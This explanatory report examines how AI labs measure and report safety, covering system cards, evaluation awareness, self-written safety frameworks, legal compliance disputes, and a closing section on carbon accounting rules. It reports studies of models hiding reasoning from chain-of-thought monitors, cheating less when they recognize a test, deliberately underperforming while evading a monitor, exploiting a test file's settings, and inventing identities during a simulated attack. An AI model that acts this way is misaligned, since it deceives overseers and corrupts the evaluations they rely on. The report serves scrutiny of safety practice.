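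Recent system cards include results that don't fit this pattern. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5, one of its most capable models, as an agent and found that it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. OpenAI reports a measure that clearly gets worse as models improve, so a laboratory could not present greater capability as progress on it. OpenAI's models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, and monitors check it for signs of misbehavior. A model that can control what it writes there could hide its intentions. OpenAI tested for this control by instructing models to reason under odd constraints, such as alternating capital and small letters. In reasoning of similar length, GPT-5.5 complied 1.7 percent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 percent and Astra 60.9 percent.

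Ren and colleagues recommended reporting how closely each safety benchmark correlates with capability. OpenAI's alignment section gives no such correlations. It compares Astra mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers can't tell how much of any difference comes from safety training and how much from a generally better model. OpenAI does correct for a simpler distortion on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers that tends to give longer replies more points. Adjusting for length lowers Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7.

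### Choosing which scores to publish

Chatbot Arena was also the subject of a dispute about selective reporting. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that the site had let a few large companies privately test many unreleased versions of their models and publish only the results they liked. It counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

Testing many versions can raise the best score even if no version is better than the others. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and chance gives their measured scores a standard deviation of about 10 points. The highest score will on average be about 20 points above the true level.

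The study also found that companies had very unequal access to the site's data, which they could use to train models that its voters would like. It estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received less than a third.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed the study's numbers and simulations and said that each company decides how many versions to submit. It also said that it publishes a score only for the version a company releases, not the highest score from private testing. Armand Joulin of Google DeepMind objected that Google had submitted only one version of its Gemma 3 model for testing before release.

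LMArena's reply addresses the problem of lucky scores well if enough new votes come in after release. But a company that picks the voters' favorite from 27 versions has still fitted its product to the leaderboard more closely than a company that submits one. Meta had also promoted Llama 4 with the score of an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version it released for download. LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted its rules the way it expected companies to, and changed them.

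Chatbot Arena's operator had records that researchers could analyze, but Chatbot Arena doesn't test for dangerous behavior. The laboratory usually holds the only complete record of a safety test. Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders generally can't tell whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

A laboratory can also change a safety record by replacing its tests. In the Astra card, OpenAI retired two of its three tests for the most dangerous level of biological capability and introduced three new ones. It had good reasons for doing so. One of the retired tests required models to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target, and some earlier versions of Astra inferred from the phrase "single_true" in a file setting that there was only one right answer. OpenAI reported the old results one last time, and work on the replacements began before it tested Astra. But OpenAI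 also set the thresholds for the new tests, after internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts, and it concedes that setting them is difficult. Results from the new tests can't be compared directly with earlier ones, just as PUE figures couldn't be after a change of measurement boundary.

Some tests do stop being useful. Lee gives the example of MMLU, once a standard test of general knowledge. Leading models have scored between 88 and 93 percent on it since 2024. About 6.5 percent of its questions contain errors, so scores can hardly go higher, and companies have stopped reporting them.

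Laboratories do publish results that reflect badly on them. The Astra card includes AISI's finding that the model attacked simulated open-source software projects during a hacking test, for example by inventing identities to win the developers' trust. Laboratories also correct their mistakes, including one that an outsider would have had great difficulty finding. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first stated that the only questions from ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test, in the model's training data were the public training questions. The correction stated that the data had also included public test questions, although the reported scores came from a separate set that the model had not seen.

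### Models that recognize a test

An AI model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested, whereas a chiller uses the same power whether or not anyone is reading the meter. Recent models recognize tests more often than earlier ones did. Researchers usually measure this recognition by looking for signs of it in the model's written reasoning, so they miss any that the model doesn't write down.

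OpenAI found such signs in 9.6 percent of Astra's replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 percent in the original conversations. In Apollo's tests of deception and sabotage, the rate was 41.1 percent at high reasoning effort and 50.6 percent at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because signs of recognition were so common and it had so little time to test.

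Anthropic's method can also detect recognition that the model does not express. An AI investigator with tools for examining the model's internal activity reviews each test conversation, and another model judges whether recognition affected a substantive choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), this happened in 43 percent of the audit conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. These figures are not comparable with OpenAI's or Apollo's because the methods and tests differ. Cheema mainly objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how recognition changed the model's behavior, so readers don't know how far to adjust the results.

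One way to check whether a model behaves differently in a test is to tell it that it is in one. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave two Anthropic models a task that they could complete by cheating, and in some runs told them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. This reduced cheating from 34 to 7 percent of runs for Fable 5.2, but only from 57 to 53 percent for the older Fable 5.1. The research, which peralice describes as very tentative, took a few days and used a single task, chosen because it was especially likely to show a difference.

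If the result holds more widely, it would undermine many safety scores. Suppose a model cheats in 34 percent of cases when it thinks the work is real and in 7 percent when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes half of its tests, the laboratory will measure:

0.5 × 7% + 0.5 × 34% = 20.5%

The model would then cheat about two-thirds more often in real use than in the tests. If it recognized nine in ten tests as tests, the measured cheating rate would be 9.7 percent, and the laboratory might report a large improvement even though the model's behavior in real use had not changed.

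Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In AISI's hacking test, Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and a model may be more likely to attack targets it believes are fake. AISI doesn't yet know how much this influenced Astra. It also points out that other companies' models have wrongly described parts of real systems as simulated before attacking them, so mistaking a real system for a simulation can be dangerous.

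OpenAI checked whether Astra did better on the replayed coding tasks because it recognized that it was being tested. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned being in a test, Astra still had 57 percent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 53 percent fewer on the full set. This is reassuring, but the models may have recognized some tests without writing so.

Capability tests have a related weakness, because a model could deliberately score low. OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its share of correct answers fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of its deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it would underperform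 by choice. But OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did.

### What laboratories withhold, and why

Laboratories have two strong reasons to keep some details of their tests secret. The first is misuse. OpenAI doesn't publish the scenarios behind its biological tests, because they could help an attacker, but it has shown them to selected outside experts. It also withholds the names of a browser and an operating system in which Astra found previously unknown vulnerabilities, since attackers could exploit the flaws before the developers fix them.

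The second problem is contamination. Once test questions are on the internet, they can end up in training data, and later models may memorize the answers. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI thinks contamination may have inflated the result. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

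Companies also have trade secrets to protect. Brundage and colleagues, who favor much stricter outside scrutiny, accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential.

But these reasons cover only some of what is missing:

| Detail a laboratory may leave out | Does misuse or contamination explain it? |
|---|---|
| Test questions and model answers | Yes, both |
| Detailed attack scenarios and unpatched vulnerabilities | Yes, misuse |
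| Exact prompts and tools used for elicitation | Sometimes, misuse |
| Number of attempts and of refusals | No |
| Number and qualifications of the experts behind a baseline | No |
| Whether the laboratory set the threshold before it saw the score | No |
| How many other tests it ran and did not report | No |
| How recognizing the test changed the results | No |

A company could publish everything marked "no" without revealing any test questions. Some of it, especially the last item, takes work to produce, and a laboratory that tests dozens of models before each release may not have it ready, but that is a practical difficulty rather than a safety reason to withhold it.

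### Standards for system cards

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard in *STREAM*, initially for tests of chemical and biological capability. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, campaign groups and AI companies. Under the standard, a laboratory explains how a test relates to a threat and how it built and scored the test. It also reports which version of the model it used, how it elicited the model's abilities, how the model and the human experts performed, and how the results affected its decisions. The standard comes with a three-page template, and laboratories can report much of this information without publishing the test questions.

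OpenAI's entry on the tacit-knowledge test would do fairly well by this standard. It explains the threat, the format, the treatment of refusals and the threshold, and connects the result to a decision. It is weaker on the experts behind the baseline and the number of runs. OpenAI gives more detail in the same card for TroubleshootingBench, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, where it reports 156 questions and a baseline from 12 experts with doctorates.

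A common format would make system cards easier to compare, much as the measurement categories did for PUE. But STREAM is voluntary and covers how a laboratory reports a test, not whether it chose the right one. A laboratory could follow STREAM fully for every test in its card and still leave out a test that went badly.

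## Safety frameworks that laboratories write for themselves

A laboratory's frontier safety framework sets out how it will respond to the results of its safety evaluations. In the framework, the laboratory names a danger, sets a capability threshold for it, describes how it will test for it, and lists the safeguards a model needs once it crosses the threshold. The laboratory also names the people who decide, and usually gives them some discretion to make exceptions.

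### How a framework works

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is a useful example because the model crossed a threshold that no OpenAI model had crossed before. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, given suitable tools and access, it can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

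Under the framework, a High model needs safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt that development until it has specified them. In August 2026, when Astra was close to the Critical threshold, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was also tightening controls on its research systems and preparing a new version of its framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring requires about 20 percent extra computing. On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold, and two days later it released the model with stronger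 safeguards.

So a self-written framework can burden the company that wrote it. But the 2025 text did not specify the Critical safeguards, and OpenAI defined them when it had a model that needed them, so outsiders could not judge them beforehand. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working in late September on a framework for the safety documents it thinks developers should be required to have before continuing such training.

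At OpenAI, an internal advisory group reviews the evidence, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework gave the decision to "the appropriate corporate governance body", as quoted in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer).

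### Three definitions of one danger

All three laboratories have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, because such AI could bring on the other dangers faster than anyone can prepare for them. The table uses OpenAI's Critical level and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Company | Threshold for faster progress | Threshold for automated research |
|---|---|---|
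| Anthropic | Progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost |
| OpenAI | A new generation of models takes one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A research agent that outperforms human scientists |
| Google DeepMind | Use of AI makes progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast | A model could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

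If AI tripled the pace of progress at all three companies, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would probably have crossed a threshold. OpenAI would probably have reached its High threshold, which it defines as the equivalent of giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, but it would still be short of Critical.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) works through what "doubling" means. Suppose that in a normal year the company has three times as much computing as the year before, and its algorithms use it three times as efficiently. Together these amount to a ninefold gain:

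Normal year: 3 × 3 = 9

Two normal years in one: 9 × 9 = 81

The threshold requires the second figure. If AI helped researchers make two years' worth of algorithmic progress in one year, while computing grew at its normal rate, the gain would be 3 × 9 = 27, which is only a year and a half of normal progress. Researchers could therefore double their output without crossing the threshold.

Measuring this acceleration is difficult even with full access to the company's data. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put it at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the evaluator METR, which read the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's own figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned against that view.

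On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus for its share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The policy allows this with good reason, because waiting for benchmark results would mean acting after the research had already sped up. But the forecasts are not public, so outsiders can't check the finding. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

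Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for threats, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and outside review of its risk reports. It must also become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company marked a version of this goal as completed in October, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with its own bug bounty programs. Meeting the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to pause anything, whereas the policy it had until February 2026 required a pause if it crossed a threshold without the required safeguards.

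### Revisions since 2023

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks with risk thresholds and the safeguards each threshold would trigger. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds. These promises were voluntary, and each company set its own thresholds.

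The companies have since made many changes. These are among the most important:

| Date and company | Old rule | New rule | Timing | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Anthropic | Full tests after three months of improvements, with a sixfold safety margin | Six months, with an informal estimate of the margin | One week before an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Frequent tests were rushed, and the margin was impossible to measure with confidence |
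| April 2025, OpenAI | Persuasion is a tracked danger | Product rules and investigations of misuse cover persuasion | One day before o3 | Persuasion does not fit the framework's definition of severe harm |
| May 2025, Anthropic | Security standard excludes only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state | It excludes all sophisticated insiders and all those compromised by a state | Eight days before Claude Opus 4, the first model under the standard | Theft by a few insiders adds little to the risk |
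| February 2026, Anthropic | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Delay required only in certain competitive situations | Two weeks after Anthropic reported difficulty ruling out a threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 | Pausing alone could make the world less safe |
| July 2026, Anthropic | AI doubles the rate of progress | Progress must actually speed up, and seem likely to keep accelerating | Sixteen days before the system card for Claude Opus 5 | Steady progress is not the runaway improvement the threshold is meant to catch |

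A revision might correct a bad rule or remove one that was about to restrict the laboratory. To help tell which, readers can ask whether the old rule would have been faulty regardless of the next model, and whether that model would have broken it.

The October 2024 changes look mostly like corrections. Anthropic (2026) lists the lapses it found in its first year, including a round of tests that finished three days late. The company would not have needed to double the testing interval to excuse that delay. The sixfold margin was supposed to ensure that tests gave warning well before a model became dangerous, but Anthropic had no way to measure it. Still, the company removed that margin without setting another fixed one.

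Another change from that period is harder to defend. Collman and colleagues point out that Anthropic originally promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford to pause training, and later removed the promise. Setting money aside was feasible, and the changelog in the current policy doesn't mention the removal.

OpenAI's reasons for dropping persuasion from its framework remain unclear. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by thezvi, recalls that the old Critical threshold described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI had rated its earlier o1 model Medium for persuasion, one level below the rating that would have blocked release, so the rule was close to blocking a release, but there is no public evidence that it would have stopped o3. OpenAI argued that other policies were better suited to the problem, including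 limits on political campaigning with its products. thezvi accepted that persuasion partly needs a societal response, but not that this justified dropping it. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months later, so a framework can evidently include such a rule.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch found the structure of OpenAI's new framework more sensible and welcomed its attention to misaligned models used inside the company. But ailabwatch doubted that the document was much of a commitment, because OpenAI did not specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

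Anthropic's May 2025 change has the most suspicious timing, because the company narrowed its security standard just before it first had to meet it. Its reasoning is plausible. The standard was meant to address the danger of large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that gets past a model's safeguards) than through theft. There is no public information on whether Anthropic could have met the old standard, so outsiders can judge the change only by its timing and the company's argument.

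The July 2026 change also came one week before the date on which METR thought the threshold might already have been crossed. It settled a real ambiguity about how to measure a doubling in the rate of progress. If progress would have slowed without AI, AI tools could double the rate compared with that slower path while only keeping it steady. Anthropic decided that this should not count. Four months later the company declared the threshold met anyway, so the revision did not avoid that finding, if that was its purpose.

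### Anthropic drops its unconditional pause

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest case of a company removing a constraint that was about to limit what it could do. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* confirms that this commitment to pause had been part of the policy from the start. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated AI research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

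The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps the more demanding safeguards as recommendations, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company concedes that this situation had not yet arisen.

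The old rule was also badly designed, because it penalized a company for finding danger in its own tests. A limit on PUE has a similar flaw, since it gives an operator a reason to count its overhead as computing. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, describing "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because any other finding would have forced a very costly slowdown. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. The rewrite fixed the flaw by removing the consequence of finding danger, but giving the tests to someone else would also have fixed it.

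In exchange, Anthropic now requires itself to publish a risk report every three to six months that assesses the absolute level of risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. The report must also cover competitors' behavior if that plays a major part in the argument. The earlier policy had no equivalent of this overall assessment, but no result in a risk report automatically stops a model. Anthropic must also publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade itself on them, though it describes these goals as "not hard commitments".

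### If a competitor moves first

Anthropic's policy has always included an exception based on what other developers do, and the exception has grown. The 2023 version let the company loosen the policy substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly developing AI in a way likely to cause imminent catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection. If it did so, it had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation.

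Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has treated proceeding as the default rather than the exception. Once Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the automated research threshold, the policy requires it to delay in only two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Such evidence is hard to get when several laboratories are at similar stages and keep their best models secret. Anthropic can still choose to pause in other situations.

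In April 2025, OpenAI introduced its own competitor clause, which allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. According to The Decoder, it may do so only if the overall level of risk does not rise. OpenAI also promised to first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

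These clauses respond to a real problem, but if one company lowers its safeguards because of a rival, the rival then faces a less careful competitor and has grounds to lower its own. OpenAI's conditions would slow this down if OpenAI applied them strictly, but OpenAI itself judges whether they are met.

Competition has not prevented all restraint. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November so that safety and security could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive also announced that it was taking first steps toward rules it would like to see in legislation. One step is to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research to improve future models. The wait could grow longer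 over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate today's systems from extremely powerful ones. The waits would then total 84 days. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and hopes to formalize it. Until then, the company can drop the wait more easily than it dropped the pause.

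### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

The most detailed outside assessment of these documents, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025), scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a score, the relevant quotations, the reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion.

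Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, with 8. The median was 18. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of its peers on every criterion:

| Area | Best practice among the twelve | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 75% | 20% |
| Treatment: safeguards | 54% | 21% |
| Identification: finding the dangers | 47% | 16% |
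| Analysis: setting and measuring thresholds | 39% | 17% |
| Overall | 54% | 18% |

The gap is widest in governance, even though companies can borrow practices from other industries without waiting for new science. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored close to zero on looking for unidentified dangers. Stelling and colleagues also found that phrases such as "may consider" often qualified the most important actions, including pausing development, which makes it hard to tell afterward whether a company kept its word.

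The scores measure what the companies wrote down. A careful company with a short document would do badly, and a careless one could raise its score by adding promises, because the criteria mostly reward making a commitment rather than its quality. Scoring also involves judgment, and the assessors work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that had helped develop the underlying standard. The combined best score of 54 percent shows that some company has adopted each practice, but not that a single company could easily adopt them all. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Anthropic's score of 34 percent is for a policy that the company replaced two months later.

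### The argument that frameworks imply too much confidence

Collman and colleagues make a more basic criticism of five frameworks from before April 2025, comparing the companies' position to crossing a minefield. The frameworks dealt with dangers that the companies could detect, and some described research on better detection, but almost none made allowance for dangers that nobody could yet detect. The review appeared in a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, though the series gives its authors' views and not the institute's.

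Collman and colleagues argue that a framework should lead to an estimate of total risk. That requires asking how likely the company is to overlook a dangerous capability, fail to detect one in testing, or lack an adequate safeguard, and how much risk remains after everything it does. None of the five frameworks set out a process for estimating these probabilities. Anthropic, for example, acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but left them out of its commitments because the danger was not well enough understood, which Collman and colleagues consider a reason to assume more risk.

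The risk that remains after a model passes a safety test depends on how often the test misses dangerous models. Suppose that one model in five has a certain dangerous capability, and that the test catches 90 percent of these models and never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 models, 20 are dangerous and 2 of those pass, along with the 80 harmless ones, so about 2.4 percent of the models that pass are dangerous (2 ÷ 82). If the test catches only half of the dangerous models, the figure rises to about 11 percent (10 ÷ 90). A framework that treats both results as "below the threshold" hides a more than fourfold difference in risk.

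Collman and colleagues suspect that companies avoid such estimates because honest ones would show that continuing is reckless. A more charitable explanation is the one Anthropic gives in its current policy, where it argues that the field is moving too quickly to specify in detail which tests or safeguards will be enough. A made-up probability would also be easy to game, since nobody could prove that a company's 1 percent should have been 10 percent. Collman and colleagues reply that even a guess is useful if a company publishes it, because others can then challenge it. The risk reports that Anthropic introduced in 2026 partly do this, since they must assess total risk and weigh it against the benefits, but the policy doesn't require a numerical estimate.

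### From promises to legal duties

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, including for models they use only internally. A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

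In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding, while Gallagher argues that loss of control is, if anything, a greater risk with models that act on their own. xAI risked only criticism at the time, but under SB 53, California could ask a court to decide whether the company had broken its own rule.

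Because each company chooses its own thresholds, tests and safeguards, it can lower its legal risk by making vague promises instead of precise ones. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document for the law, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards tied to them. Anthropic says it keeps the documents separate because legal definitions differ from its own and it wants its main policy to focus on the worst dangers. OpenAI (2026) published its own legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May, and says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

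Separate documents make sense for a company that operates under several laws. They also mean that Anthropic could remove its pause commitment from one document without changing its promises in the other.

### The first disputes over compliance

The Midas Project, the watchdog group Gallagher writes for, challenged OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. OpenAI had classified the model as High in cybersecurity. The group argued that the Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI had released the model without adequate ones. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act independently over long periods. It also acknowledged having no robust way to test for that ability.

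Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, read the text and found no ambiguity. People outside OpenAI can rely only on what it published, even though the company knows best what it intended. OpenAI's reading also makes the safeguard depend on a capability that the company can't reliably measure, so the safeguard might never apply. Gallagher notes that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model is released.

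The group's complaint about Google depends on what counts as a new model. Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, that the existing evaluations applied, and that further tests by Google had confirmed the model's safety. The following week, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro and published a separate model card for it. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, which seems likely but is not proven. If Google ran the extra tests, the dispute is mainly about whether it published the results in time.

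These accounts come from a critic that campaigns on the issue, though they include the companies' defenses. Dean Ball, whom Gallagher quotes as a defender of SB 53, sees its lack of detailed requirements as a strength because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to settle on the best standards. Ball may well be right about technical details, but the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is hardly a deterrent. Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year when Gallagher wrote, so the company took in that much in less than half an hour.

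Governments that adopted PUE took the formula from the industry but set the limit themselves. An operator can still get under the limit by moving its batteries into the racks, but it can't choose a different limit. Under SB 53, by contrast, the state enforces whatever limits the company has chosen. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is somewhat closer to the PUE model, since companies that sign it have to submit frameworks that meet specified criteria. Data centers were easier to regulate because they already had an agreed unit and years of published figures when Beijing or Berlin set a limit. Dangerous capabilities have no such unit, and even the three laboratories that have defined the acceleration of AI research disagree on whether the threshold for concern should be twice the normal speed or five times.

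## Who gets to change the measure

A laboratory can rewrite its own safety framework whenever it likes. Changing a measure that many companies share is harder, because companies that score well on it have reason to keep it and their rivals have reason to replace it. Two such disputes were under way at the end of 2026. One was over the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's 2015 rules for Scope 2 emissions. The other was over pretraining loss, a measure of how badly an AI model predicts text, which OpenAI wants laboratories to use as a basis for shared limits on their models.

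### What the Scope 2 proposal would change

The Protocol started revising its Scope 2 rules in 2022. In July 2025, after two years of drafting, its Independent Standards Board approved a set of proposals for public consultation. Companies would continue to report both location-based and market-based emissions, but the market-based method would become much stricter. The main changes, as GHG Protocol describes them, are:

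| Question | Rule since 2015 | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| When must a plant generate the clean power? | As close as possible to the time of use, in practice the same year | The same hour, for large organizations |
| Where must the plant be? | In the same market, which can be very large | Where it could plausibly deliver power to the buyer |
| What emissions rate applies to electricity without certificates? | The residual mix, or the grid average if there is no residual mix figure | The residual mix, or a rate for fossil fuels only |

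The second change is called "deliverability". The third has had less attention but could sharply raise some companies' figures. In the earlier example, a data center with a solar farm still used 1,600 MWh of ordinary grid power a day, which came to 640 tonnes at the grid average. If there were no residual mix figure and the local fossil plants emitted 0.7 tonnes per MWh, the company would have to report 1,120 tonnes, more than its location-based figure of 960.

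The proposal also makes several concessions. Most organizations would be small enough to keep matching their electricity annually. Large ones without hourly data could use a standard profile of how demand varies over the day, and a legacy clause could let existing long-term contracts keep their credit.

### Who would lose least

*Tech giants clash over how to measure their carbon footprint* (McDonnell, 2025) reports that Google favors the proposal's stricter approach, while Amazon and Meta defend the market-based system as the best way to cut emissions across the economy. Each company supports the rule that gives more credit to what it has already bought. Google has worked toward hourly matching since 2020. Amazon has backed projects in 30 countries, and under the proposal those projects would count only when and where they could supply its own sites.

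Feibus writes that without a legacy clause, more than 90 percent of today's certificate market would no longer qualify. Only Google, Microsoft and a few utilities, service providers and financiers would avoid a costly reset lasting several years. Microsoft therefore has less reason than Amazon to resist the change, but that is not evidence that Microsoft supports it. Even Google would need clean power for roughly 93 percent of its electricity use in North America, hour by hour, to keep its market-based emissions there at 7 percent of the location-based figure.

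Some suppliers would gain from hourly accounting. Constellation, the largest operator of nuclear plants in the United States, supports the change, and its reactors run at night, when a solar certificate would be worth nothing to the buyer. Companies that provide emissions data also viewed the change more favorably than most respondents to the consultation did, and it would require much more data. A company with a large data center in a cloudy, windless place would have to pay more for clean power or report higher emissions.

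McDonnell describes a wave of lobbying by technology companies and energy providers, most of which would say very little on the record. According to Feibus, most of the consultation responses were private, so outsiders can't compare each company's requests with its public statements. Both camps have helped fund the Protocol and have paid for research on hourly matching. This doesn't show that money has decided anything, but readers have little evidence that wasn't funded by one side or the other.

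The opponents' most visible move was a joint statement to the Protocol in 2026. Insurance Journal reports that more than 60 companies, including Amazon, Apple, BYD, FedEx, General Motors and Patagonia, asked for some of the changes to be optional. Environmental consultants and nonprofits also signed. An optional rule would suit everyone who signed, because companies that score well on hourly matching could advertise their scores and the rest could ignore the rule.

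### The case for each side

Supporters of hourly matching say it would make companies' clean power claims more accurate. Matthew Brander, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh who belonged to the Protocol's working group until January 2026, told Insurance Journal that the current rules let companies claim electricity they could not physically have used. Supporters also expect stricter matching to give companies a reason to invest in clean power at the hours and places where it is scarce. Developers concentrate in the sunniest and windiest places, so some grids have more clean power than they can use at certain hours and too little at others.

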